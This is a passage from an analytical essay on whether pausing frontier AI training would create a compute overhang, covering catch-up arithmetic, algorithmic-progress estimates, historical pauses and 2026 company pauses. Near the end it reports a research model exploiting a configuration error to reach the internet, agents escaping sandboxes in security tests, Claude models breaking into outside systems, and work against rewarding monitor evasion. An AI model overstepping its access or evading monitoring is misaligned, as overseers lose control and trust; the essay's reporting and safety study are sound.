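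The catch-up share also rises if growth without a pause would have been slower. Epoch AI doubts that frontier developers can keep up their recent pace, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If the two companies began with 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled theirs each year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as world supply. If training runs would have grown threefold a year, a doubling during the pause would give a catch-up share of ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63, which is at the break-even point. Developers would then lose less progress per year of pause and regain a larger share of what they lost.

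Gan's model produces a stronger rebound because it assumes that computing power doubles every six months, whether or not there is a pause. A developer that starts a year late has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original research schedule with one eighth of the total instead of half. Gan takes the doubling time from the growth of training runs since the early 2010s, some of which came from longer runs and larger budgets. This rate is a high estimate for the chips that would accumulate during a pause, since the computing power of newly sold chips now doubles every nine months. OpenAI's total roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which matches Gan's rate, but a single company can grow by taking a larger share of the industry's supply, which the industry as a whole cannot do. Gan acknowledges that the model takes the growth of computing power as given.

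### Why a larger run may not work at first

These calculations assume that developers can turn extra chips directly into a better model. But the chips must first be in working data centres with enough electricity, and developers must then know how to use them. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main constraint on the largest systems by 2030.

Before a final training run, developers run a long series of experiments at several scales, produce artificial training data and train models that they never release. This preparation is why final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. During a pause, developers could continue the small experiments but not those near the size of the next run. They would have to guess more about which methods still worked at full scale, and a wrong guess could waste a very expensive run.

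This matters more when the step between training runs is larger. If usable computing power doubled every year, the first run after a two-year pause would be four times as large as the last one before it. Training runs normally grow by more than that in a year, so developers have plenty of experience with such steps. If usable computing power grew 2.5-fold a year during a three-year pause, the step would be about 16-fold, and developers would probably want at least one intermediate run.

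Such work can take a long time even for companies that can learn from more advanced developers. Epoch AI argues that even if a company with less computing power instantly understood a rival's new methods, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, plus time to find out what worked. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax and Z.ai, which both follow more advanced developers, spent most of their research computing on something other than final training runs. Developers emerging from a pause would not have more advanced developers to learn from.

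All this makes a jump within days or weeks unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out within a year. Developers could use the pause to prepare data, plan runs and improve their software. Afterwards, they would also have more computing power for experiments and could carry out several at once.

### OpenAI's use of the argument

Altman's February 2023 statement for OpenAI gave a smaller compute overhang as a reason to want human-level AI early. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data-centre capacity then grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its computing power rose more, about 17-fold, because the chips also improved. The company committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

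The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats this as proof that the original reason was "hollow", because Altman would not have hurried to build more hardware if he had wanted to limit its build-up. The supplement calls the episode a case study in how AI executives adopt whatever argument might excuse racing ahead.

One defence is that Altman was using "overhang" in its older sense, for the hardware that exists when the first human-level system arrives. If the world's stock of chips grows steadily whatever OpenAI does, an earlier arrival means less hardware for that system to spread across. On this reading, Altman was making a coherent argument about timing, not predicting what would happen after a pause.

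The defence explains the statement better than it explains the spending. OpenAI's purchases encourage manufacturers to make more chips, which enlarges the overhang in the older sense too. Even if those chips are in constant use, and so are not an idle backlog, their owners can move them to a new system when one becomes available. The expansion would fit Altman's original reasoning only if it brought human-level AI forward so much that fewer chips existed when it arrived than otherwise would have. Nobody has shown that it had such a large effect on the date.

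The inconsistency is a reason to doubt OpenAI's motives, but it has little bearing on whether hardware would accumulate during a pause. The expansion matters more, because a pause that began in late 2026 would start with many times as many chips as one that began in early 2023. Developers would then have more hardware to redirect into training when the pause ended, even if nobody bought another chip during it.

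## Would algorithms keep improving during a pause?

Chips are only part of what developers could bring out of a pause, because researchers might also spend it finding better ways to train models. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed result. If a model that took 9 units of computing last year takes 3 this year, algorithms have become three times as efficient. A developer that still spends 9 units can then train a model as good as one that would have taken 27 with the old methods. Researchers call the 27 units the developer's effective compute:

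effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that much of the measured gain may come from better training data.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

To estimate how fast algorithms improve, researchers need to know when each model came out, how capable it is and how much computing its training took. One approach is to pick a level of capability and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less computing. With so few models at each level, this can give an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computing. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold gain every month, or about 244-million-fold a year.

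The other approach is to fit an equation to many models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability score and relates it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *b* stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* was 0.168. To get the same improvement from computing power alone, a developer would have had to multiply it each year by

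e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues covers language models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers 2023 to 2025.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training | 10× | 2–50× |
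| MIRI | 16× or 60×, depending on the averaging | 2–200× |

MIRI's figure is so high partly because it measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers find cheaper ways to reach a capability that already exists. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. During a worldwide pause, nobody would build a stronger model for others to copy. The catch-up rate would then show how fast existing capabilities spread to developers with fewer chips, but it would be a poor guide to how far the best methods advance.

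The estimate also varies widely by capability level, from a twofold yearly gain at one level to about 30,000-fold at another. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic added that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that many get better answers by using more compute each time they are run, which isn't included in training compute. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

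The lower estimates also have problems. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Epoch AI concedes that this could have distorted the result badly in either direction. None of the estimates fully accounts for later stages of training, such as the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, because developers rarely publish how much computing power those stages use.

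### Gains that depend on scale

All these rates come from years when training runs kept growing. If that growth produced much of the measured progress, the rates would be a poor guide to how fast algorithms would improve during a pause.

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped components of a small modern model for older ones and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed at that size by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

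They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. They estimated this advantage at about 77-fold for training runs of the size common in 2017 and, by extrapolation, about 350-fold for runs of 2023. They could explain a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, after including a better balance between model size and data and several smaller improvements. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and the better balance, both of which depend on scale for their value.

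On these figures, most of the transformer's advantage came with the switch itself, and larger runs then multiplied it by perhaps four or five. A pause would prevent that further gain, but it wouldn't necessarily stop 88% of algorithmic progress. Researchers could still invent an advance like the transformer, though they might not recognise it, since a method that works best at large scale can look ordinary in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including regulatory ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

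Their evidence for large models is thin. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. But Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any size made a small version of GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient, whereas improvements that need scale have brought gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is one of the improvements that need scale. It did little for the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019, but became important once models were large enough to run short of memory.

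Better data may depend less on scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took training recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on every combination of the two. Over those years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Researchers can do most work on data, such as filtering web pages, with small experiments. However, the gains may be smaller for large models, which can learn from large amounts of mediocre text. Most of the newer data sets are also selected from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can only help so much.

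Studies of small models give a rough idea of how fast methods improve when scale stays fixed. Patel and Han's figures work out to a 1.57-fold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by a self-described non-expert, discusses nanochat, a program that trains a model that matches GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The essay attributes a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100, spread over seven years, is about 1.9-fold a year. Both rates may be too high for a pause, because researchers working on small models could borrow ideas from frontier work throughout the years measured.

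### What could researchers discover under a cap?

Even if large runs make an idea more valuable, finding the idea may take little computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train leading open models, and estimates how much computing the original researchers used to develop each one. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computing, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

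About half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, or a cap of eight H100 chips. These caps are far stricter than most proposals. They also cover a project's whole research effort, whereas a typical pause would limit each training run and let researchers do as many permitted runs as they could afford.

Algorithmic innovations are requiring more computing, though. Among those that needed a significant amount, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation in this group would require 10²⁴ operations in 2028. A cap at GPT-4's scale, roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would still allow that.

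Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, not the earlier failures or the later work showing that an idea held up in large models. For an idea like the transformer, that later work can take far more compute than the discovery. The two findings are therefore compatible. Researchers under a cap could keep producing candidate ideas but would find it harder to tell which would work in much larger models.

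Developers might also try harder to improve algorithms. A company that couldn't plan a larger training run for the next year could move its engineers to efficiency work, and smaller companies could compete at the frontier because everyone would have the same limit. DeepSeek shows how scarcity can lead to efficiency. US export controls restricted its access to the best chips, yet it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for a comparable model. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable improvements were ones that work best at scale, and V3 was itself a large experiment, with 671 billion parameters.

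It is hard to say how much more effort developers would put into efficiency under a cap, because any saving already lets them train a better model with the same chips. The best sign that progress would continue is Epoch AI's 2026 observation that capabilities had improved over the previous year although training compute had grown little. Epoch thought better data was the more likely reason. Individual improvements to the later stages of training have often improved models as much as using 5 to 30 times more compute would, and developers could still apply such improvements to their existing models under a cap on large runs.

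### Could more research labour replace computing power?

AI agents could supply much more research labour during a pause, and the value of that labour depends on how badly research needs computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines the question with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs:

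speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is computing power, *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is negative and computing power stays fixed, even unlimited labour cannot raise the speed above

2^(−1/ρ)

Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit algorithmic progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. The estimate for American manufacturing is −0.4, which would set the limit at about 6 times the present speed.

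Davidson considers most of these limits implausibly low and thinks ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would let progress become at least 32 times as fast. The economic studies covered changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measured the effect of adding workers rather than of making them cleverer. Cleverer researchers could also get more from each chip by designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.

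A sceptic can answer that algorithmic progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest runs. The compute needed for those doesn't fall, because developers keep making the largest runs larger. Davidson replies that the world has had enough compute for fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. Josephson suspects that this leaves out how large "small" experiments have become. Leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s for them, which is probably enough to show which ideas will scale.

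The data can't settle whether algorithms would keep improving during a pause. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that labour easily replaces computing power in its basic model, but can hardly replace it at all if progress requires experiments at frontier scale. Whitfill and Wu also co-authored *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls those findings inconclusive.

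For a pause of a year or two, the limits matter less than the argument about them suggests. With ten times as much labour and no extra computing power, the formula gives progress 1.8 times as fast if ρ is −1 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 0. The difference becomes large only when labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. Total computing power could also keep growing under a cap on large runs, since chips for smaller experiments would still accumulate. The cap would rule out experiments above a certain size, so its effect depends on whether researchers need experiments that large.

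Cheap labour could still outweigh the effect of a cap if AI research began to speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating, with no growth in human labour or computing power, if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the condition doesn't seem to hold yet, but they think the gain has been rising. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that, once AI systems do the research, effective compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. A pause that didn't restrict algorithmic research would offer little protection against such growth.

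### Adding algorithms to the catch-up share

As before, suppose that the computing power for a training run would grow fivefold a year without a pause and twofold during one. Suppose also that algorithms would improve threefold a year without a pause, which is within the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and twofold during one. Effective compute would then grow 15-fold a year without the pause and fourfold during it. The catch-up share is

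ln(2 × 2) / ln(5 × 3) ≈ 0.51

If the pause leaves algorithmic progress untouched, it becomes

ln(2 × 3) / ln(5 × 3) ≈ 0.66

In the earlier example, an immediate two-year pause broke even at a share of about 0.63, so the pause helps in the first case and does slight harm in the second. It breaks even when algorithms improve about 2.7-fold a year during the pause.

Other assumptions within the published ranges move the share a long way:

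| Algorithmic progress per year without a pause | During the pause | Catch-up share |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | None | 0.26 |
| 3× | 2× | 0.51 |
| 3× | 3× | 0.66 |
| 6× | 3× | 0.53 |
| 6× | 6× | 0.73 |
| 10× | 10× | 0.77 |

All these inputs are assumptions. The doubling of usable computing power is a guess about investment, and nobody has observed how fast algorithms improve when the largest runs stop growing. A figure near twofold is reasonable given the small-model studies, but those studies leave out the later stages of training, which have produced many recent gains.

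The formula also treats algorithms and computing power as separate. If some efficiency gains come from larger runs, developers would regain those gains only to the extent that they regained scale. If scale explained all of the threefold progress, the share would fall to 0.43, the value for computing power alone. If scale explained half, and the other half continued unaffected, the share would be about 0.55.

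A limit on computing power would slow the rise in capability rather than stop it, because developers could still apply better methods straight away to models of the permitted size. The example assumed instead that capability stays level during the pause and that developers apply everything they have learned at the end. Under a computing limit, if algorithms still improved threefold a year, capability would rise at about 41% of its normal speed, and only the extra computing power would cause a jump afterwards.

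Safety research benefits when developers use new methods as they find them, at least in the example. If the pause doesn't slow algorithmic progress, a two-year pause yields 22.2 units of safety when developers do this and 21.5 when they save the methods for the end. Without a pause, the total is 21.6. The differences are small, but the pause increases the total in the first case and reduces it in the second.

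### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

The drawback is that AI systems keep getting more capable under the cap. Suppose that with today's methods, a dangerous model would take 100 times as much computing power as the cap allows. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to a third each year, a training run within the cap could produce such a model after about 4.2 years. It would take 6.6 years if they cut it to half each year, and 2.6 years if they cut it to a sixth.

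To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, by two thirds each year if algorithms improved threefold annually. Each reduction would bring more companies, universities and data centres under the rules. Barnett warns that governments may eventually be unable to monitor all the computing power that matters. MIRI's higher figures apply here because they measure how quickly the computing power needed for a capability falls once somebody has it. At 16-fold a year, a model that needed 10,000 chips to train would need about 40 of the same chips two years later.

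### Would a cap change what researchers build?

Some critics of a pause worry more about the direction of algorithmic research than its speed. If developers can't make current models larger, they have more reason to look for new kinds, and safety methods designed for today's language models might not work on those. Barnett, who favours slowing algorithmic progress, also thinks it plausible that strict caps would shift research towards systems that take less computing power to develop and train.

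New algorithms could change how models reason. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read those steps for signs of trouble. A commenter under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* wondered whether researchers had nearly run out of ways to improve such models, and mentioned an alternative: models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Switching to those would remove the readable steps, which are one of the few direct ways to check what a model is doing.

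A more radical change would be an entirely new kind of AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is by a writer who expects a kind that needs very little computing power to train and could advance suddenly to far beyond human ability. A cap on training runs would be almost useless against such a system, and would make matters worse if it led researchers to develop the system sooner.

Developers might make this change even without a cap, because they already look for cheaper methods and a readable chain of reasoning gives them no commercial advantage if an unreadable one works better. Researchers under a cap would also have plenty of conventional work to do, such as improving data or refining the later stages of training. None of these sources measures how a cap on computing power would divide research between conventional work and alternatives to it. If the cap were near the current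 frontier, language models would still be the most profitable systems to build, and most of the money would probably stay with them. A cap far below the frontier would give developers a much stronger reason to try other kinds of systems.

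## Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

The catch-up shares in the previous examples depend on guesses about how chips and methods would change during a pause, which nobody has tried. But wars and laws have interrupted other technologies, and those cases provide historical evidence. Heninger searched for such cases in December 2023 and found no good example of an overhang.

He looked for cases where something outside a technology, such as a war or a regulation, stopped its progress while its main input kept improving, as chips might for AI or engines for cars. When the pause ended, the better input would let the technology climb quickly back to its old trend. He defined "progress" and "input" loosely to catch as many cases as possible. Progress could mean lower cost, higher output or better performance, and the input could be as broad as a country's industrial capacity.

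Most of his data came from two collections. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden technological progress has 21 case studies, mostly of record performance. In total he examined several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then a rapid return to the trend, and he looked into the cause wherever he saw that pattern. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later legalized.

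### Cars, cables and reactors

The closest match was the land speed record, the fastest speed any vehicle has reached over a kilometre or a mile. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and substantial progress resumed only in 1963. Over the next two years the record rose extremely fast.

Better engines explain the surge. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Even so, the record did not quite reach its pre-war trend, and it soon stalled again. After an earlier gap in the same record, speeds had risen only at their old rate.

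Heninger adds that few people cared much about land speed. The most expensive record cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most, and he suspects that with more at stake, somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner and progress would have been smoother. That reasoning applies when builders are free to use a better input but have little incentive to do so. A legal pause would stop AI developers from using better chips in large training runs however much they wanted to, and they would have strong reasons to hurry once it ended.

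The graph that looks most like an overhang is for optical cables. It plots the rate at which a cable carries data multiplied by the distance it can carry them. Progress paused, then returned to the old trend and stayed on it for more than a decade. The cause was technical, though. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three to work together, so it came late and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators show a similar pattern, with waves of progress from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Each type of machine approached its limits before physicists found a better one.

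Heninger excludes both technologies because no outside event stopped them. One commenter objected that growth after an obstacle disappears shouldn't depend on whether the obstacle was technical or legal. The objection seems partly right, since the cables show that a technology can return to its trend when one missing piece has been holding up other improvements. But cable engineers spent the pause working on the changes they needed, whereas AI developers under a cap could not work on the largest models and might come out of it less prepared.

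Prohibition, which banned alcoholic drinks in the United States from 1920 to 1933, is a better example of a ban that ended. Industrial methods improved during those years, and other countries kept making alcohol. Heninger could not find comparable figures for production costs before and after the ban, so he used consumption, which was lower after the ban than before it. That gives no sign of a sudden fall in cost, but the evidence is indirect because people can drink less for other reasons, such as the Great Depression, which was under way when the ban ended.

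American nuclear reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules made construction costs rise steeply. Supporters of nuclear power argue that lighter rules could cut costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. They don't predict a full return to the earlier trend, which would require costs to fall by a factor of about a million. Heninger grants that the trend would probably not have lasted long enough to produce such a fall, and he fitted it to only four years of data.

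The rules are still in place, so this example can't show what would happen if they were lifted. A commenter expected some catch-up, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The industry would first have to rebuild its workforce and factories, so growth would start slowly and then speed up, and the cost of materials would limit how far prices could fall.

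Heninger concluded that after a ban, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower speed than jump back to its earlier trend, though he still considers an overhang plausible. He offers several tentative explanations for the lack of examples of technologies catching up. Temporary bans tend to last, or to leave stricter rules behind. A ban would end the excitement that draws money and talent to a young technology. Investors might return quickly, but people who had changed careers would take longer. Manufacturers of an input the technology depends on would improve it more slowly if one of their main customers stopped buying it.

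### How much can a search like this show?

Most of the several hundred graphs don't test the claim, because nothing external ever stopped the technologies they track. Heninger reports that many pauses ended in similar or slower growth, but he doesn't say how many had an outside cause or an input that kept improving. Of the cases he describes, only land speed and Prohibition involve an outside restriction that later disappeared. Land speed partly rebounded, and the cost data for Prohibition are missing.

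A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose somebody found *n* pauses that really were comparable, and developers caught up after none of them. The highest underlying rate of catching up that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of the technologies in a sample caught up after a pause, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of catching up would be 3% for a hundred cases, 26% for ten and 78% for two. A hundred failures to catch up would therefore nearly settle the question, but two would leave it open.

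The search was also better at finding full rebounds than partial ones. A technology that regained two thirds of its lost progress would stay visibly below its old trend, and its faster growth would be easy to miss on a noisy graph. Partial rebounds still matter, because in the earlier example an immediate two-year pause did harm once developers regained about 63% of the progress they had lost.

The most important objection is that AI may differ from most of these technologies, as the commenter at AI Impacts described, because its progress may depend mainly on an input that would get cheaper even during a pause. When progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself, stopping that research leaves few new advances to catch up with afterward. Land speed fits the objection well, because record cars depended on engines that other people were developing for other purposes, and it is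 the only case in the survey where growth was faster after an outside pause.

But record cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so their long pause didn't slow engine development, whereas a long AI pause could cut demand for chips. The comparison therefore suggests that AI would rebound after a pause short enough for chip production to continue roughly as planned, but would rebound much less after a long pause.

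Another commenter proposed the United States navy between the world wars, a case closer to an international agreement on AI. After the Washington Naval Conference, the leading naval powers largely stopped building new battleships until the treaty ended in 1936. Aircraft kept improving in the meantime, which made aircraft carriers more valuable. By the commenter's count, which treats a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-size one, the United States had 7.3 carriers when the war began and 61.2 by 1945.

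A writer on naval history replied that the war explains the growth. The United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, and without the war it would not have had more than 30 full-size carriers by 1945, even with no treaty. Records of total tonnage seem to show a surge for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. The records are also unreliable, because they mix warships with support ships and appear to be wrong by a factor of ten at some points.

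So we can't use this case to separate the effect of accumulated technology from that of wartime spending. It suggests that growth after a restriction depends partly on why the restriction ended. If an AI agreement collapsed because governments had begun to fear one another, they might spend far more on AI than they would have without the agreement. Even the commenter who proposed the navy as an example expected AI to be less advanced after a pause than it would have been without one, despite a sudden burst of progress when the pause ended.

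None of this gives a usable estimate of the catch-up share for AI. But the survey is evidence against assuming that a technology automatically returns to its old trend, as the alarming versions of the overhang objection do. A survey limited to cases in which a law or a war stopped the use of an improving input could improve on this one. One commenter suggested looking at what happened when patents on an important input expired and its price fell.

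### Pauses at AI companies in 2026

By late 2026, there had also been interruptions within AI. OpenAI's began on 20 July, when it shut down a service that its training runs used. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

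OpenAI continued much of its other work, including smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to test its new safeguards. On 7 August it put extra restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, after finding signs that the model could carry out very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. These figures cover only reinforcement learning, where the restrictions mainly changed which models researchers worked on.

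The pause delayed Astra. *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, in The Straits Times, reports that much of the work on it was still suspended on 18 August, with no date for resuming. When it came out as GPT-6 Astra, it took first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's previous leading model with 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra's lead isn't evidence of catching up, because OpenAI was already testing its abilities in early August, and the large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for later versions.

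In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models, this time also stopping internal use of them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed without internet access.

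OpenAI spent part of the pause on security research. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services. Some of these let the agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted training. The research used existing AI systems, and it shows that at least this kind of safety work can make progress while training is stopped.

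OpenAI soon had a better model. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a separate index of model performance and ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task. This rules out a long setback, but not a delay of a few weeks, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would have released these models without the pauses.

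Anthropic's interruptions were narrower. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones briefly, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It also paused some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks while engineers built a safeguard against rewarding models that evade monitoring. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that most but not all of these exercises had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

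The suspended evaluations were safety work, and most training apparently continued without them. A company's "pause" can therefore interrupt the study of dangerous abilities more than it interrupts their development.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, after Epoch AI updated its scores. Epoch AI reports that the new score was above the trend since late 2024, when companies introduced models that reason before they answer. A rebound could explain this result, but so could AI agents speeding up research, or just a good model. Epoch AI cautions that it is only one data point. Anthropic had also paused much less of its training than OpenAI, so it had less to catch up on.

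### Why a company's pause is a poor test

These pauses were too short for their effects to be measured. Eleven days is 3% of a year, so a pause of that length would hold back the best score on Epoch AI's index by a full point only if that score were rising by more than 33 points a year. Epoch AI's recent change of method moved the scores of strong models by about one point on average, and the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 was only five points. Small departures from trend may also be getting harder to detect. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

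Short pauses also leave little time for an overhang to form. If the computing power available for a training run grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with new chip sales, it would rise by about 4% in two weeks and more than sixfold in two years. The absence of a visible jump in October 2026 is therefore very weak evidence of what would follow a long pause.

A general pause would also differ from a single company's because nobody would be ahead. When one company stops, its rivals keep working, so it can learn from what they release and has a strong commercial reason to catch up. Investors and staff also had little reason to leave OpenAI over a few weeks' delay, whereas Heninger expects a ban to drive many of them away. These differences would make it easier for a single company to catch up than for a whole industry, but a few weeks leaves little time to accumulate chips, which would make any jump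 smaller. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Even a real slowdown at one company might not show in the industry's results. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came closer to the top of the capabilities index than any Gemini model since February, according to Epoch AI. That could mean pauses had held back Google's competitors, but one strong release from Google would produce the same result.

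### Limits on chip exports to China

The restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China have lasted much longer. The United States introduced broad limits in 2022 and has never fully lifted them. Since then, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies have kept training models with the chips they could get, and DeepSeek's efficient methods show how much they could still improve.

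Chinese companies remain fairly close to the frontier and make many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that in October 2026 the best open-weight model performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. This lag doesn't measure the effect of the chip limits, because Chinese developers might have trailed without them and can shorten the lag by learning from the leaders' models.

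For the overhang objection, though, export limits are almost the reverse of a pause. They keep chips from developers who are free to train models as large as they can, whereas a cap on training lets chips accumulate while developers can't use them for the largest runs. The limits are also still in place, so we can't yet observe a return to trend. If the United States removed the limits, the speed at which Chinese developers closed the gap would show how quickly extra chips lead to better models. But they could still learn from more advanced American models, so they would probably progress faster than developers emerging from a worldwide pause with the same number of new chips.

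## Is a late pause worth more than an early one?

Some people accept premise 1, that safety research needs capable models, and conclude that a pause should wait until developers are close to a dangerous system. The integral model's results supported this view when the pause was long enough and began at the right distance from the threshold.

### Saving the pause for the end

Zach Stein-Perlman calls the valuable last stretch before dangerous systems arrive "crunch time". Astral Codex Ten drew on his comments to describe a "surgical pause", which differs in timing and length from the six-month pause in the 2023 open letter. Developers would stop just before they built dangerous AI, when alignment researchers had the most advanced systems to experiment on, and would pause for as long as they could without losing their lead. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years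 behind, the pause could last almost two years.

In principle, a leading company could pause late without a treaty or a law, by using up its lead on safety work. According to the newsletter, OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had promised, with varying degrees of credibility, to do so when the time came.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no regulator, is unlikely to become permanent, and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But a company can pause this way only for as long as its lead lasts. When Bostrom wrote the paper, it was unclear who was ahead, and he put any lead at a few months.

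He also sees a political risk in stopping too soon. People may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another one later, when it would do more good. An early pause doesn't always prevent a later one, since OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. But a company's pause of a week or two is far less disruptive than an international one, so governments might well be harder to persuade a second time.

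### What waiting costs people alive today

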